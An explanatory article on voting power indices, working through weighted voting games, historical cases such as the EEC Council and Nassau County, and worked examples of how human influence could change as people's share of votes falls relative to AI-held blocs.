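# Voting power indices and how influence depends on a bloc's share of votes or resources

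## Weighted votes, quotas and pivotal members

Voting power is the ability of a member of a decision-making body to change what the body decides. The subject matters most where members hold unequal numbers of votes, as countries do in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and shareholders do in a company. There, a member's ability to change the outcome is usually not proportional to its votes, and it can be zero for a member with nearly a third of them. Researchers measure this ability with power indices, which count how often a member's vote changes the outcome. The same theory applies to the question of whether people would have 40 percent of the influence in a system where they hold 40 percent of the votes or resources and AI systems hold the rest.

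The question comes from writing on gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humanity could slowly lose control of its institutions without any takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they depend on human labour and participation. Each job or decision that passes to a machine weakens that dependence a little, and no single step marks the loss, so these writers describe influence as shrinking gradually. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critical survey of such scenarios, finds the same assumption in several other accounts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores effective human agency from 0 to 1, but concedes that one number does not show how influence is spread among people.

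Human influence may not fall smoothly as people's share of economic resources falls. Shares are still a tempting measure of influence, partly because economists already publish them. Kulveit and colleagues cite two for the United States: labour receives about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. In the milder of their scenarios, people stay rich in absolute terms while AI systems command a growing share of economic resources. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that one of the research priorities Kulveit and colleagues set is to find the thresholds past which human influence breaks down. Control of resources works like a vote only in some settings, but where people do vote, the thresholds can be worked out by hand.

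### The weighted voting game

The standard model is the weighted voting game. Each of n members has a weight, the number of votes it casts, and a proposal passes if the members in favour have a total weight of at least q, the quota. The game is usually written [q; w₁, w₂, ..., wₙ]. In [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], for example, members A, B, C and D have 4, 3, 2 and 1 of the ten votes, and a proposal needs six to pass. A's share, its weight divided by the total, is 40 percent.

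In this simple model, members vote yes or no, never abstain, and cannot split their votes. The quota is normally more than half the total votes, because otherwise two opposing camps could both win (Walther, 1976, *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value*).

A coalition is any set of members who vote the same way. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, avoid the word because in ordinary politics it suggests a standing alliance, whereas in this theory the members of a coalition need never have spoken to each other. A coalition is winning if its weight meets the quota. In [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], A and B win with seven votes, and A, B and D win with eight but would still win without D. A minimal winning coalition loses if any one member leaves, and this body has three of them: A with B, A with C, and B with C and D.

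A member is pivotal when its vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Other writers call such a member critical, decisive or a swinger. Suppose B and C have voted yes. They have five votes and need six, so D's single vote would carry the proposal, and A's four votes would have the same effect. In general, a member with weight w is pivotal exactly when the other yes votes add up to at least q − w but less than q. Below that range, the proposal fails even with the member's vote, and above it, the proposal passes anyway. The influence a member gets from its weight therefore depends on how often the other yes votes fall in this range.

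Four further terms describe special positions.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | A member who is never pivotal, whatever its weight | The third member of [68; 34, 34, 32]: the first two win together, and neither can win with the third alone |
| Veto player | A member without whom no coalition wins | The first member of [6; 5, 3, 2]: the other two have only five votes |
| Dictator | A member whose own vote settles every outcome | The first member of [6; 7, 2, 1] |
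| Bloc | A group whose members always cast their votes together | The two members with 30 votes in [51; 40, 30, 30], if they always agree, act as one member with 60 |

The last example shows that a member's influence can change while its votes stay the same. When the three members vote separately, any two can pass a proposal, so the member with 40 votes is pivotal whenever the other two disagree. Once those two form a bloc, they can pass any proposal on their own, and the member with 40 votes becomes a dummy.

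A member with few votes can have as much power as one with many. In Walther's example, the game [100; 99, 98, 2], any two of the three members make a majority, so the member with 1 percent of the votes has the same power as the member with almost half. Weights affect the outcome only by determining which coalitions win, and very different weights can produce the same winning coalitions.

### Luxembourg, 1958 to 1972

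The six countries that founded the European Economic Community in 1957 gave their governments weighted votes in its Council of Ministers. West Germany, France and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. The quota was 12 of the 17 votes, so the game was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, even though, as Leech (2003) points out in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, it had a quarter of West Germany's votes with 0.57 percent of West Germany's population. A member with one vote is pivotal only if the other yes votes total exactly one less than the quota, which here means 11. The other five countries all had even weights, so their yes votes could total 10 or 12 but never 11. This follows from arithmetic and, as Leech stresses, requires no power index or theory of how governments behave.

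Luxembourg might not have noticed that its vote could never change the outcome. Felsenthal and Machover count 64 ways the six countries can split between yes and no, and Luxembourg is on the winning side in 32 of them. If every split is equally likely, a dummy gets the result it voted for half the time by luck, so getting favourable outcomes fairly often is poor evidence of influence.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that the textbook account is incomplete, because Luxembourg was powerless only when the Council voted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Under the treaty, weighted votes without such a proposal required 12 votes from at least four countries. West Germany, France and Italy together had the 12 votes but needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg.

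The same article considers what happens if Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg settle their position by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes as a bloc. The Council becomes [12; 5, 4, 4, 4], and Luxembourg gains a say through the bloc even under the pure weighted rule. If West Germany, France and Belgium are in favour and Italy and the Netherlands are against, Luxembourg decides which way all five votes go. The case has some practical relevance because the three countries did cooperate closely, but the voting rule alone does not show whether they acted as a bloc.

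In 1973 Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined, and the members revised the weights. Luxembourg now had two of the 58 votes, so its share fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percent, but it gained power. The quota was 41 and the four largest countries together had 40, so Luxembourg's two votes could help them reach it. Felsenthal and Machover report that Luxembourg was the only existing member to gain from enlargement, in 1973, 1981 and 1995, and they attribute this mostly to blunders in setting the weights.

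### Nassau County, 1964

Luxembourg's share was small, and its misfortune resulted from a coincidence of even numbers. The board of supervisors of Nassau County, New York, is more worrying because the share involved was large. The board weighted its six members' votes roughly by population. Hempstead had two supervisors with 31 votes each, Oyster Bay had 28, North Hempstead 21, and the small cities of Long Beach and Glen Cove two each. A simple majority of the 115 votes was 58, so the game was [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2].

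North Hempstead held 18 percent of the votes but was a dummy. Its 21 votes could be pivotal only if the other yes votes totaled between 37 and 57. That could not happen, because one of the three large members together with both cities had at most 31 + 2 + 2 = 35 votes, and any two of the large members had at least 31 + 28 = 59. The two cities were also dummies. Oyster Bay, with only seven votes more than North Hempstead, had the same power as a Hempstead supervisor with 31, provided Hempstead's two supervisors voted independently. If they had always voted alike, their 62 votes would have been enough to pass any measure, and Oyster Bay would also have been a dummy.

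According to *Calculating Corruption*, a textbook chapter, this board prompted the lawyer John Banzhaf to devise the index named after him. His 1965 article, *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*, defined a legislator's power as the ability, by voting, "to affect the passage or defeat of a measure". New York's highest court adopted that standard two years later, as *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (Spatt, 1993), a federal judgment on the county's later voting plan, recounts. The state court held that a weighted plan would be invalid if some legislator could never cast a deciding vote.

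The textbook figures don't fully match the legal record. They give Hempstead 62 of 115 votes, or 54 percent, but in 1968 a New York court ruled against Nassau's system partly because Hempstead had less than half the board's votes despite having over half the county's people. The arithmetic above is correct for the rule as textbooks give it, but it is less certain how closely that rule matched the board's practice.

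The plan the county adopted in 1972 shows how strongly the quota affects voting power. It distributed 130 votes as 35, 35, 32, 23, 3 and 2 and set the majority at 71, although 66 would have been a bare majority. Hempstead's 70 votes were now one too few, so Glen Cove's two votes could carry a proposal that both Hempstead supervisors supported and everyone else opposed. No member was a dummy any longer. The reviewing court objected that Hempstead, with 56 percent of the population, could not pass anything alone.

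Leech found the Nassau pattern in the IMF, where most countries sit in groups that elect a joint director. In one such group in 2003, Spain, Mexico and Venezuela each had between 26,000 and 31,000 of the 92,989 votes, so any two of them made a majority. The five Central American members together held 10 percent of the votes but could never be pivotal, even as a bloc.

### When weight is a fair guide, and the case of 40 percent

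Influence is sometimes proportional to votes. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, feared that state delegations in the House of Representatives would vote as blocs. Virginia would have ten delegates to Delaware's one but, he argued, "more than ten times as much power and influence" (quoted in *Voting Power and the Electoral College*). Martin was right that power can be out of proportion to votes, but wrong about this case. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, checked the 13 delegations as blocs, [33; 10, 8, 8, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1], and found power almost exactly proportional to weight. With that many members of varied size, the possible totals of the others' votes lie close together, so there is no wide gap between totals in which a member's votes would make no difference.

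A world in which people hold 40 percent and AI systems hold 60 could resemble either kind of body. The New York court's example of an invalid plan was a single legislator with 60 percent of the votes, who has all the power under simple majority. Suppose that people vote as one bloc, AI systems vote as another, and each decision is a single yes-or-no vote. Under simple majority the game is [51; 60, 40] and people are a dummy, as they would be even with 49 percent. With a quota of 61, neither bloc can pass a proposal without the other, so people are a veto player and can stop any proposal. If the quota stays at 51 but the AI votes belong to two independent members with 30 each, the game is the [51; 40, 30, 30] of the table above, and people decide the outcome whenever the two AI members disagree.

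## The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices

Dummies and dictators are easy to identify, but most members of most bodies are neither, and comparing their power requires a numerical measure. Two indices are commonly used. The Banzhaf index is the fraction of all combinations of the other members' votes in which a given member is pivotal. The Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all orderings of the members in which that member is pivotal, assuming members join the yes side one at a time. The two indices often give similar figures. When they differ, the choice between them depends on what voting power is taken to mean, and different questions about people and AI systems call for different meanings.

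### A worked example with three members

Suppose AI systems always vote as one bloc with 50 votes, people always vote as another with 49, and a third party has one vote. A proposal needs 51 votes to pass, so the game is written [51; 50, 49, 1]. The AI bloc cannot pass a proposal alone, but it is a veto player because the other two have only 50 votes together.

To find a member's Banzhaf index, list every way the others could vote and count the cases in which the member is pivotal. With n members, the others can split between yes and no in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. If member i is pivotal in ηᵢ of them, then

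Banzhaf index of i = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

With three members, there are four cases to check for each. The AI bloc is pivotal in three of the four, all except the one where both of the others vote no. People are pivotal in only one, when the AI bloc votes yes and the third party votes no. If both vote yes, the proposal passes anyway, and if the AI bloc votes no, it fails even with people's 49 votes. The third party is also pivotal in only one case, when the AI bloc votes yes and people vote no.

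These values add up to 5/4, because two members can be pivotal in the same vote. For example, when the AI bloc and people vote yes and the third party votes no, either of the first two could defeat the proposal by switching. The normalised Banzhaf index divides each value by the total, so the results always sum to one. Here they are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, members join the yes side one at a time in some order, and the pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the quota. Three members can join in six orders.

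| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| AI, people, third party | 50, 99, 100 | People |
| AI, third party, people | 50, 51, 100 | Third party |
| People, AI, third party | 49, 99, 100 | AI |
| People, third party, AI | 49, 50, 100 | AI |
| Third party, AI, people | 1, 51, 100 | AI |
| Third party, people, AI | 1, 50, 100 | AI |

The AI bloc is pivotal in four orders of the six, and each of the others in one. Larger bodies have too many orders to list, so the usual formula groups them. If s other members join before member i, those s can arrive in s! different orders and the remaining n − s − 1 in (n − s − 1)! orders, out of n! orders in all. Hence

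Shapley–Shubik index of i = Σ s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over every set of s other members that i would turn from losing to winning. For the AI bloc, those sets are people alone (1/6), the third party alone (1/6) and the two together (1/3), for a total of 2/3. For people, the only such set is the AI bloc alone, which gives 1/6.

| Member | Share of votes | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf |
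|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bloc | 50% | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| People | 49% | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Third party | 1% | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

The AI bloc can win with either of the other two members, so people, with 49 votes, have exactly the same influence on every measure as the third party, with one. If the third party had two votes instead, it could reach 51 with people, and any two members could win, as in Walther's [100; 99, 98, 2]. The AI bloc would lose its veto, and people's Banzhaf index would double to 1/2, although their share of the votes would fall slightly.

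### From Penrose to Coleman

Researchers invented these measures several times, often without knowing of one another's work. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, was first, in 1946, while considering how many votes each nation should have in a world assembly. As Felsenthal and Machover recount, he started from how often a member gets its way. Even a dummy gets its way half the time by luck, so Penrose measured power as the excess over one half. In 1952 he doubled this figure, and the result always equals the Banzhaf index. In the example, people are on the winning side in five of the eight ways the three members can vote. That exceeds one half by 1/8, and doubling gives 1/4.

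Felsenthal and Machover also describe a cash interpretation of the Banzhaf index. Suppose an outsider will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows the voting rule but nothing about the members' views. The most the outsider should pay to control a member's votes is that member's Banzhaf index times £1 million. In the example, the AI bloc's 50 votes are worth up to £750,000. People's 49 votes are worth up to £250,000, the same as the third party's single vote.

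Few people noticed Penrose's work. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published their index in 1954, in a short article that became one of the most cited in social science, according to *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (2009). They derived it from the Shapley value, which Shapley had published a year earlier and which game theorists interpret as an estimate of what each player in a bargaining game can expect to receive. Shapley and Shubik also wrote that any other way of assigning power would lead to "logical inconsistency", but Felsenthal and Machover show that this was a mistake. The proof that Shapley and Shubik cited does not apply to voting rules, and a valid proof from 1975 needs an extra condition that a measure of voting power has no obvious reason to meet.

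In 1965 Banzhaf, the lawyer whom Nassau County's board had provoked, rejected the Shapley–Shubik index for its "unnecessary and unreasonable assumptions about the legislative process". He instead counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the result. At first he said he was assuming nothing about how likely each combination was, but without such an assumption there is no reason to count them all equally. A year later he supplied one, arguing that every combination is equally possible before anything is known about the members.

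Banzhaf's followers added the normalised version, and people have misread it ever since. Felsenthal and Machover compare [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], where three members must all agree and a fourth has no vote, with [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], where the fourth also has a vote and any three members are enough. The change raises each original member's Banzhaf index from 1/4 to 3/8, because there are more ways to find two partners, but lowers their normalised index from 1/3 to 1/4. Anyone who tracked human influence by the normalised index alone could report a loss when that influence had grown. Another common mistake is to add up members' separate indices to measure their power as a bloc. In the six-country Council of Ministers, the Banzhaf indices of France, West Germany and Belgium summed to 0.8125, but if the three had voted as a bloc, the bloc's index would have been 0.75.

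### Coleman's objections, and the powers to prevent and to initiate

The sociologist James Coleman independently arrived at a similar measure in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman 1968), which appeared again in a 1971 collection. *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech 2001) details Coleman's two objections to the Shapley–Shubik index.

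One objection to counting orders of arrival is that it gives very small and very large coalitions much more weight than mid-sized ones. Coleman saw no reason why size should matter if the aim is to measure who can change a result. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to using power indices to explain the outputs of AI systems, plots the weights for a game with eight players. The formula above gives a weight of 1/8 to the case in which none of the other seven players has joined yet, and 1/280 to any particular set of three. The Banzhaf index gives each set 1/128.

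This objection seems weaker once one counts the sets. The seven others can form 35 sets of three but only one empty set, so the sets of three together also have a weight of 35 × 1/280 = 1/8. The Shapley–Shubik index therefore treats every size of coalition as equally likely, while the Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely and so puts more than half of its weight on sets of three or four. Either could describe a real body better, depending on how its members come to vote as they do.

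Coleman's other objection is harder to answer. In the Shapley–Shubik model, a winning coalition receives a prize worth 1, whatever the proposal, and its members divide it. But the 1 was originally only a label for a winning coalition, as 0 was for a losing one, and nothing justifies treating it as a quantity to divide. Coleman argued that most collective decisions are about whether to take an action that "carries its own consequences", which the winners cannot redistribute among themselves. He allowed exceptions, such as a party convention that chooses a candidate, where the delegations that back the winner may get something in return.

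Coleman proposed three measures to replace the index. A body's power to act is the fraction of all possible votes that end in a proposal passing. A member's power to prevent action is the fraction of passing votes in which the member could have defeated the proposal by switching to no. A member's power to initiate action is the fraction of failing votes in which the member could have passed the proposal by switching to yes.

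Under [51; 50, 49, 1], a proposal passes in three of the eight possible combinations of yes and no votes. The AI bloc could have defeated it in all three by switching its vote, and people could have done so in one. In the other five, where it fails, the AI bloc could have made it pass in three and people in one. The next table compares this rule with one that requires all 100 votes.

| | Quota 51 | Quota 100 |
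|---|---|---|
| Body's power to act | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| People's power to prevent | 1/3 | 1 |
| People's power to initiate | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| People's Banzhaf index | 1/4 | 1/4 |

People have the same Banzhaf index under both rules, even though under unanimity they can block everything but can hardly ever get anything done. The index is the harmonic mean of the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. In human oversight of AI, people need the power to prevent when the proposal is to give AI systems some new authority. To take back authority that AI systems already have, they need the power to initiate, because a veto doesn't help.

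A voting rule can also make it so hard to pass anything that no member has much power to initiate action. Coleman found that the rules of the United Nations Security Council had nearly immobilised it from the start and that enlarging the Council made this worse. Under the original rule, a resolution needed the votes of seven of the 11 members, including all five permanent ones. If members can only vote yes or no, 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes pass a resolution, or 2.8 percent. The later rule requires nine of 15 members, including the same five, which lowers the figure to 2.6 percent. These percentages are too low for the real Council, because a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution.

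### Straffin's two models of how members vote

In 1977 the mathematician Philip Straffin compared the two indices directly by showing that both equal a member's chance of being pivotal, but under different assumptions about how the others vote. Braham and Steffen (2002) state the result clearly in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power*.

The Banzhaf index follows if every member votes independently, with probability one half of voting yes. The Shapley–Shubik index follows if all members have the same probability p of voting yes, and p is drawn anew for each proposal, with every value between zero and one equally likely. Members still decide independently in the second model, but some proposals appeal to nearly everyone and others to hardly anyone. One might think of p as a proposal's quality by standards the members share.

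In the three-member example, the AI bloc is pivotal unless both of the others vote no, so for any given p its chance of being pivotal is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². At p = 1/2 this is 3/4, the Banzhaf index. The average over all values of p from zero to one is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, the Shapley–Shubik index. People are pivotal when the AI bloc votes yes and the third party votes no, which has probability p(1 − p). This is 1/4 at p = 1/2 and averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. People do worse on the Shapley–Shubik index because their vote matters only when the other two disagree, which happens less often when members share standards.

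The same method gives the general formula. The chance that one particular set of s members votes yes while the remaining n − s − 1 vote no is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹, and its average over p is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. This is the weight that Shapley and Shubik obtained by counting orderings. Very small and very large coalitions are therefore common when members' opinions move together, which resolves Coleman's puzzle about them.

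The assumption behind the Banzhaf index also allows each member to have its own probability of voting yes, which need not be one half on every proposal. As Braham and Steffen note, these probabilities must only vary independently of one another and average one half. One member may be almost certain to support a given proposal and another almost certain to oppose it. The model excludes a tendency for particular members to lean the same way.

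Real bodies often have such tendencies. Straffin also allowed for mixtures, in which members of the same group share a probability and separate groups are independent. Suppose the AI bloc and the third party share a probability, perhaps because the third party relies on AI advice, while people decide independently. The AI bloc's chance of being pivotal is then 3/4 and the third party's is 1/4, but the people's chance falls to 1/6. They have less influence with 49 votes than the third party has with one, because they are pivotal only when the other two disagree, and the shared probability makes that less likely.

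Theorists dispute whether such a result can be right. Many require that a member with more votes never have less power than one with fewer (local monotonicity), and both standard indices satisfy this. Braham and Steffen reply that votes are only one of a member's resources, and that another is its position relative to members who think alike. Felsenthal and Machover want a measure of power that uses only the voting rule, so they object even to Straffin's version of the Shapley–Shubik index, which treats the voters as "identical clones". Their standard makes sense for writing a constitution, when nobody knows who will agree with whom, but evidence about who votes alike seems too important to leave out when judging the position of people among AI systems.

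The Shapley–Shubik index can also be derived without assuming shared opinion. *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* (2018) models members voting yes or no one after another in a random order. One member's vote settles the result, either by completing the majority or by making one impossible. A member's chance of casting that vote equals its Shapley–Shubik index whenever the votes are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any pattern of yes and no depends only on how many members vote yes. Fair coin tosses satisfy that condition. In [51; 50, 49, 1], if every member tosses a fair coin, the members with 49 votes and 1 vote each settle a random roll call one time in six, but each can change the result one time in four if everyone else has already voted. The difference between the indices therefore depends partly on when in the voting influence is measured.

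### Influence over outcomes or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two ideas of power, I-power (influence) and P-power (prize), and trace most of the confusion in this field to earlier writers treating them as one. I-power is a member's ability to affect whether proposals pass, which is what Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman were measuring. Shapley and Shubik were estimating P-power, the share a member can expect of a fixed reward that goes to the winning side.

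Power as influence and power as a prize fit different kinds of politics. Felsenthal and Machover associate influence with members who care about policy, vote on each proposal by their own judgment, and are all affected by the result. The idea of a prize suits members who want office or money and will trade their votes to get it. It also assumes that members can make binding deals before they vote, which is impossible under a secret ballot because nobody can check who kept the agreement.

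Most of the worry about gradual disempowerment concerns influence. The unnormalised Banzhaf index is the natural measure of whether people could still change a law, stop an AI system from running some public service, or replace the managers of a company. These decisions affect everyone, including those who voted on the losing side. Coleman's two powers are useful where it matters whether people want to block something or bring it about.

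Other questions are about how to divide a resource. Suppose an assembly controls a fixed fund, such as the revenue of an automated industry or a stock of computing capacity, and any majority can share it out among its own members. The Shapley–Shubik index is then the standard estimate of the share each side can expect. In the example, people would receive one sixth of the fund on average, although they hold 49 percent of the votes.

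Even that could be optimistic. In *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025) mention that Le Breton and colleagues reject both indices as solutions to problems of division and prefer the nucleolus, which minimizes the greatest dissatisfaction of any coalition. In [51; 50, 49, 1] the nucleolus gives the AI bloc everything, because people and the third party compete for the same place in a majority and each can undercut the other's demand until neither gets anything. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that P-power is coherent, partly because game theory has no convincing general account of bargaining among more than two players. A figure of one sixth is therefore best read as a rough average over many possible bargains.

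The Shapley–Shubik index has a further drawback for studying decline. Members' values always sum to one, so the index can show power shifting from one side to another but not a loss of power by every member. Three members with equal votes each get 1/3 whether the rule is simple majority or unanimity. Their Banzhaf indices fall from 1/2 under majority to 1/4 under unanimity, because each member has less chance of changing the result.

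In a single weighted voting game, the two indices always rank the members in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps between them. This difference can be very large when one big bloc faces many small voters. Under more complicated rules, the rankings can differ too. Kovács and colleagues calculated both indices for the Council of the European Union, where a proposal needs the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the population, and found a rare case in which the indices rank the countries differently.

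### Computing the indices

Either index takes a few minutes to calculate by hand for a body of three, but the work grows quickly with the number of members. In a body of 50, the 49 members other than the one being measured can vote in about 560 trillion ways. Computer scientists have proved that calculating either index exactly is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems of its kind, and no known method is fast for every game. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, proved a similar hardness result for deciding in which of two games a given member has the higher index, a comparison that would show whether a rule change had raised or lowered the member's power.

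In practice the difficulty arises mainly when the weights are very large numbers. If they are whole numbers of moderate size, dynamic programming can count how many combinations of the other members produce each possible total, adding one member at a time, without listing the combinations. In [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], for example, A has four votes. With none of the other members included, the only total is 0. Including B, with three votes, adds a total of 3. Including C, with two, adds 2 and 5. Including D, with one, adds 1, 4 and 6, and a second way to reach 3. A is pivotal when the others' total is between 2 and 5. One combination gives 2, two give 3, one gives 4 and one gives 5, so A is pivotal in five of the eight combinations and its Banzhaf index is 5/8. The Shapley–Shubik index needs a larger table, which also records how many members each combination contains.

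For n members and a quota of q, the best earlier methods computed everyone's Banzhaf index in a number of steps proportional to nq, and everyone's Shapley–Shubik index in a number proportional to n²q. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, reduced these to about n + q log q and nq log q. They write the table of totals as a polynomial in which the coefficient of xʲ is the number of combinations with total j. They then multiply polynomials with the fast Fourier transform. With 100 members and a quota of 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, this cuts the Banzhaf calculation from a million steps to roughly 130,000, and the Shapley–Shubik one from 100 million to about 13 million. Kakimura and Terai divide by 2ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ⁻¹, so their Banzhaf values are half those given here.

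All these methods slow down as the quota grows, which is a problem when the weights are shares or dollars and the quota is in the billions. Analysts usually turn to random sampling instead. They draw, say, 10,000 random combinations of the other members' votes and count how often the member is pivotal, which estimates the Banzhaf index with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. But sampling cannot reliably distinguish a dummy from a member who is pivotal once in a million votes. Rounding the weights to the nearest million is even faster, but it is risky in a closely balanced body, where a single vote can decide whether the largest member has a veto.

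## How a bloc's influence changes as its share falls

As a group's share of the votes shrinks, its influence can stay level for a long time and then disappear all at once, or it can drop early and then stay level. The pattern depends on how many rivals the group faces and how large a majority a proposal needs. The figures below are worked examples, not estimates. They assume that people vote as one bloc with a share h of the votes, that AI systems hold the rest in equal blocs that vote separately, and that nobody abstains. Influence means the Shapley–Shubik index. In the first examples, a proposal passes with more than half the votes.

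### One to five AI blocs

The index is easy to calculate when people face m AI blocs of equal size. In a random ordering of the m + 1 members, people are equally likely to be in any position, so their index is the number of positions in which they are pivotal, divided by m + 1.

Against one AI bloc, the larger side decides everything. People's influence is 1 while h is above 1/2 and 0 once it is below.

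When people face two AI blocs, each bloc holds (1 − h)/2 of the votes. Suppose h is between 0 and 1/2. If people come first in the voting order, they do not have a majority yet, and if they come last, the AI blocs have already formed one. If they come second, the AI bloc ahead of them has less than half the votes, and people raise the total to a majority of (1 + h)/2. People are pivotal in one position out of three, so their influence is 1/3 throughout this range.

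When people with a share h face three AI blocs, each bloc holds (1 − h)/3. If people come second, they raise the total to (1 + 2h)/3, which is more than half only if h is above 1/4. If they come third, the two AI blocs before them hold 2(1 − h)/3, which falls short of a majority only if h is above 1/4. So when h is between 1/4 and 1/2, people are pivotal in two of the four positions and have an influence of 1/2. When h is below 1/4, they are never pivotal.

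When people hold a share h and four equal AI blocs split the rest, people in third place always complete a majority, because they raise the total from (1 − h)/2 to (1 + h)/2. In second place, they raise it to (1 + 3h)/4, which is a majority only if h is above 1/3. In fourth place, they follow three AI blocs with a combined 3(1 − h)/4, which is less than half only if h is above 1/3. People's influence, the fraction of the five positions in which they complete a majority, is therefore 3/5 when h is between 1/3 and 1/2, and 1/5 for every positive h below 1/3.

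The same method gives the figures for five AI blocs, where the steps come at 3/8 and 1/6.

| Human share | One AI bloc | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 35% | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 20% | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 10% | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |

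Much of the pattern depends on whether the number of equal AI blocs is odd or even. If it is even, the blocs can split evenly, and people then break the tie, however few votes they have. If it is odd, one side always has at least one more AI bloc than the other, so people can change the result only if their bloc is larger than a single AI bloc. Their influence therefore falls to zero when their share drops below 1/(m + 1), where m is the odd number of AI blocs. This threshold is 1/2 for one AI bloc, 1/4 for three and 1/6 for five.

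Against three AI blocs, people have the same influence with 26 percent of the votes as with 49 percent, but none with 24 percent. Someone watching for human influence to decline would therefore find it hard to step in before it was gone. Against two AI blocs, people lose influence only when their share falls to one half, and their influence then stays the same down to a single vote. A bloc's share can also overstate or understate its influence. With 30 percent of the votes, people have more than 30 percent of the influence against three AI blocs and less than that against four.

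People's influence also doesn't rise steadily as their rivals split up. When people hold 20 percent of the votes, their influence is 0 against one AI bloc, 1/3 against two, 0 against three, 1/5 against four and 1/3 against five. Every column of results in the table after the first assumes that AI systems stay divided, and whether they would is a separate question.

People's index can be zero even when the AI blocs differ in size. If people hold 20 percent and face three AI blocs, they are a dummy whenever each bloc holds less than 30 percent, as with 29, 28 and 23. No AI bloc can then reach a majority with only people's help, and any two can reach one without it. If the AI blocs instead hold 40, 25 and 15 percent, people can complete a majority with the largest bloc or with the two smaller ones, and their index rises to 1/6.

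The shares at which the steps occur do not depend on the choice of index either, because the voting rule determines them. The index affects only the height of each step. On the unnormalised Banzhaf index, people's influence against three AI blocs is 3/4 above a share of 1/4 and zero below it. Against four blocs, it is 7/8 above a share of 1/3 and 3/8 below it.

In *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) attributes the mismatch between weight and power to the fact that a member's weight counts in full or not at all. Zhang, Schneider and colleagues (2026) studied blockchains where people vote with the coins they own. In *Swimming with Whales*, they proved that no method of converting holdings into votes, combined with a fixed quota, makes Banzhaf power proportional to holdings in every case. With n members, any member with power has a Banzhaf index of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If one holding is large enough compared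 with the others, proportionality would require the small holders to have a positive index below this minimum.

In one example, five holders have 10, 90, 100, 200 and 600 coins. If votes equal coins, the largest holder is a dictator. If votes equal the square root of coins, the largest holder's Banzhaf index falls to 3/4, the three in the middle have 1/4 each, and the smallest is still a dummy. The largest holder can regain some influence by splitting its coins between two accounts, which have a joint index of 7/8 if they always vote alike.

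### Changing the quota

Suppose people again face two AI blocs, but a proposal now needs at least two-thirds of the votes. Take h between 1/3 and 2/3. If people come second, they raise the total to (1 + h)/2, which is enough. If they come last, the two AI blocs before them hold only 1 − h, which is not enough. People are pivotal in two of the three positions, so their influence is 2/3. Once h falls below 1/3, people and one AI bloc can no longer reach the quota, and the two AI blocs can reach it without people, so people's influence falls from 2/3 to 0.

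Under unanimity, every member has a veto and is pivotal only when it is the last to join. People facing two AI blocs therefore have an influence of 1/3 for any positive share, which is one reason to consider vetoes as a safeguard. Their influence is still only 1/3 when they hold 99 percent.

| Human share, against two AI blocs | More than half | Two-thirds | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
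| 60% | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 40% | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1% | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

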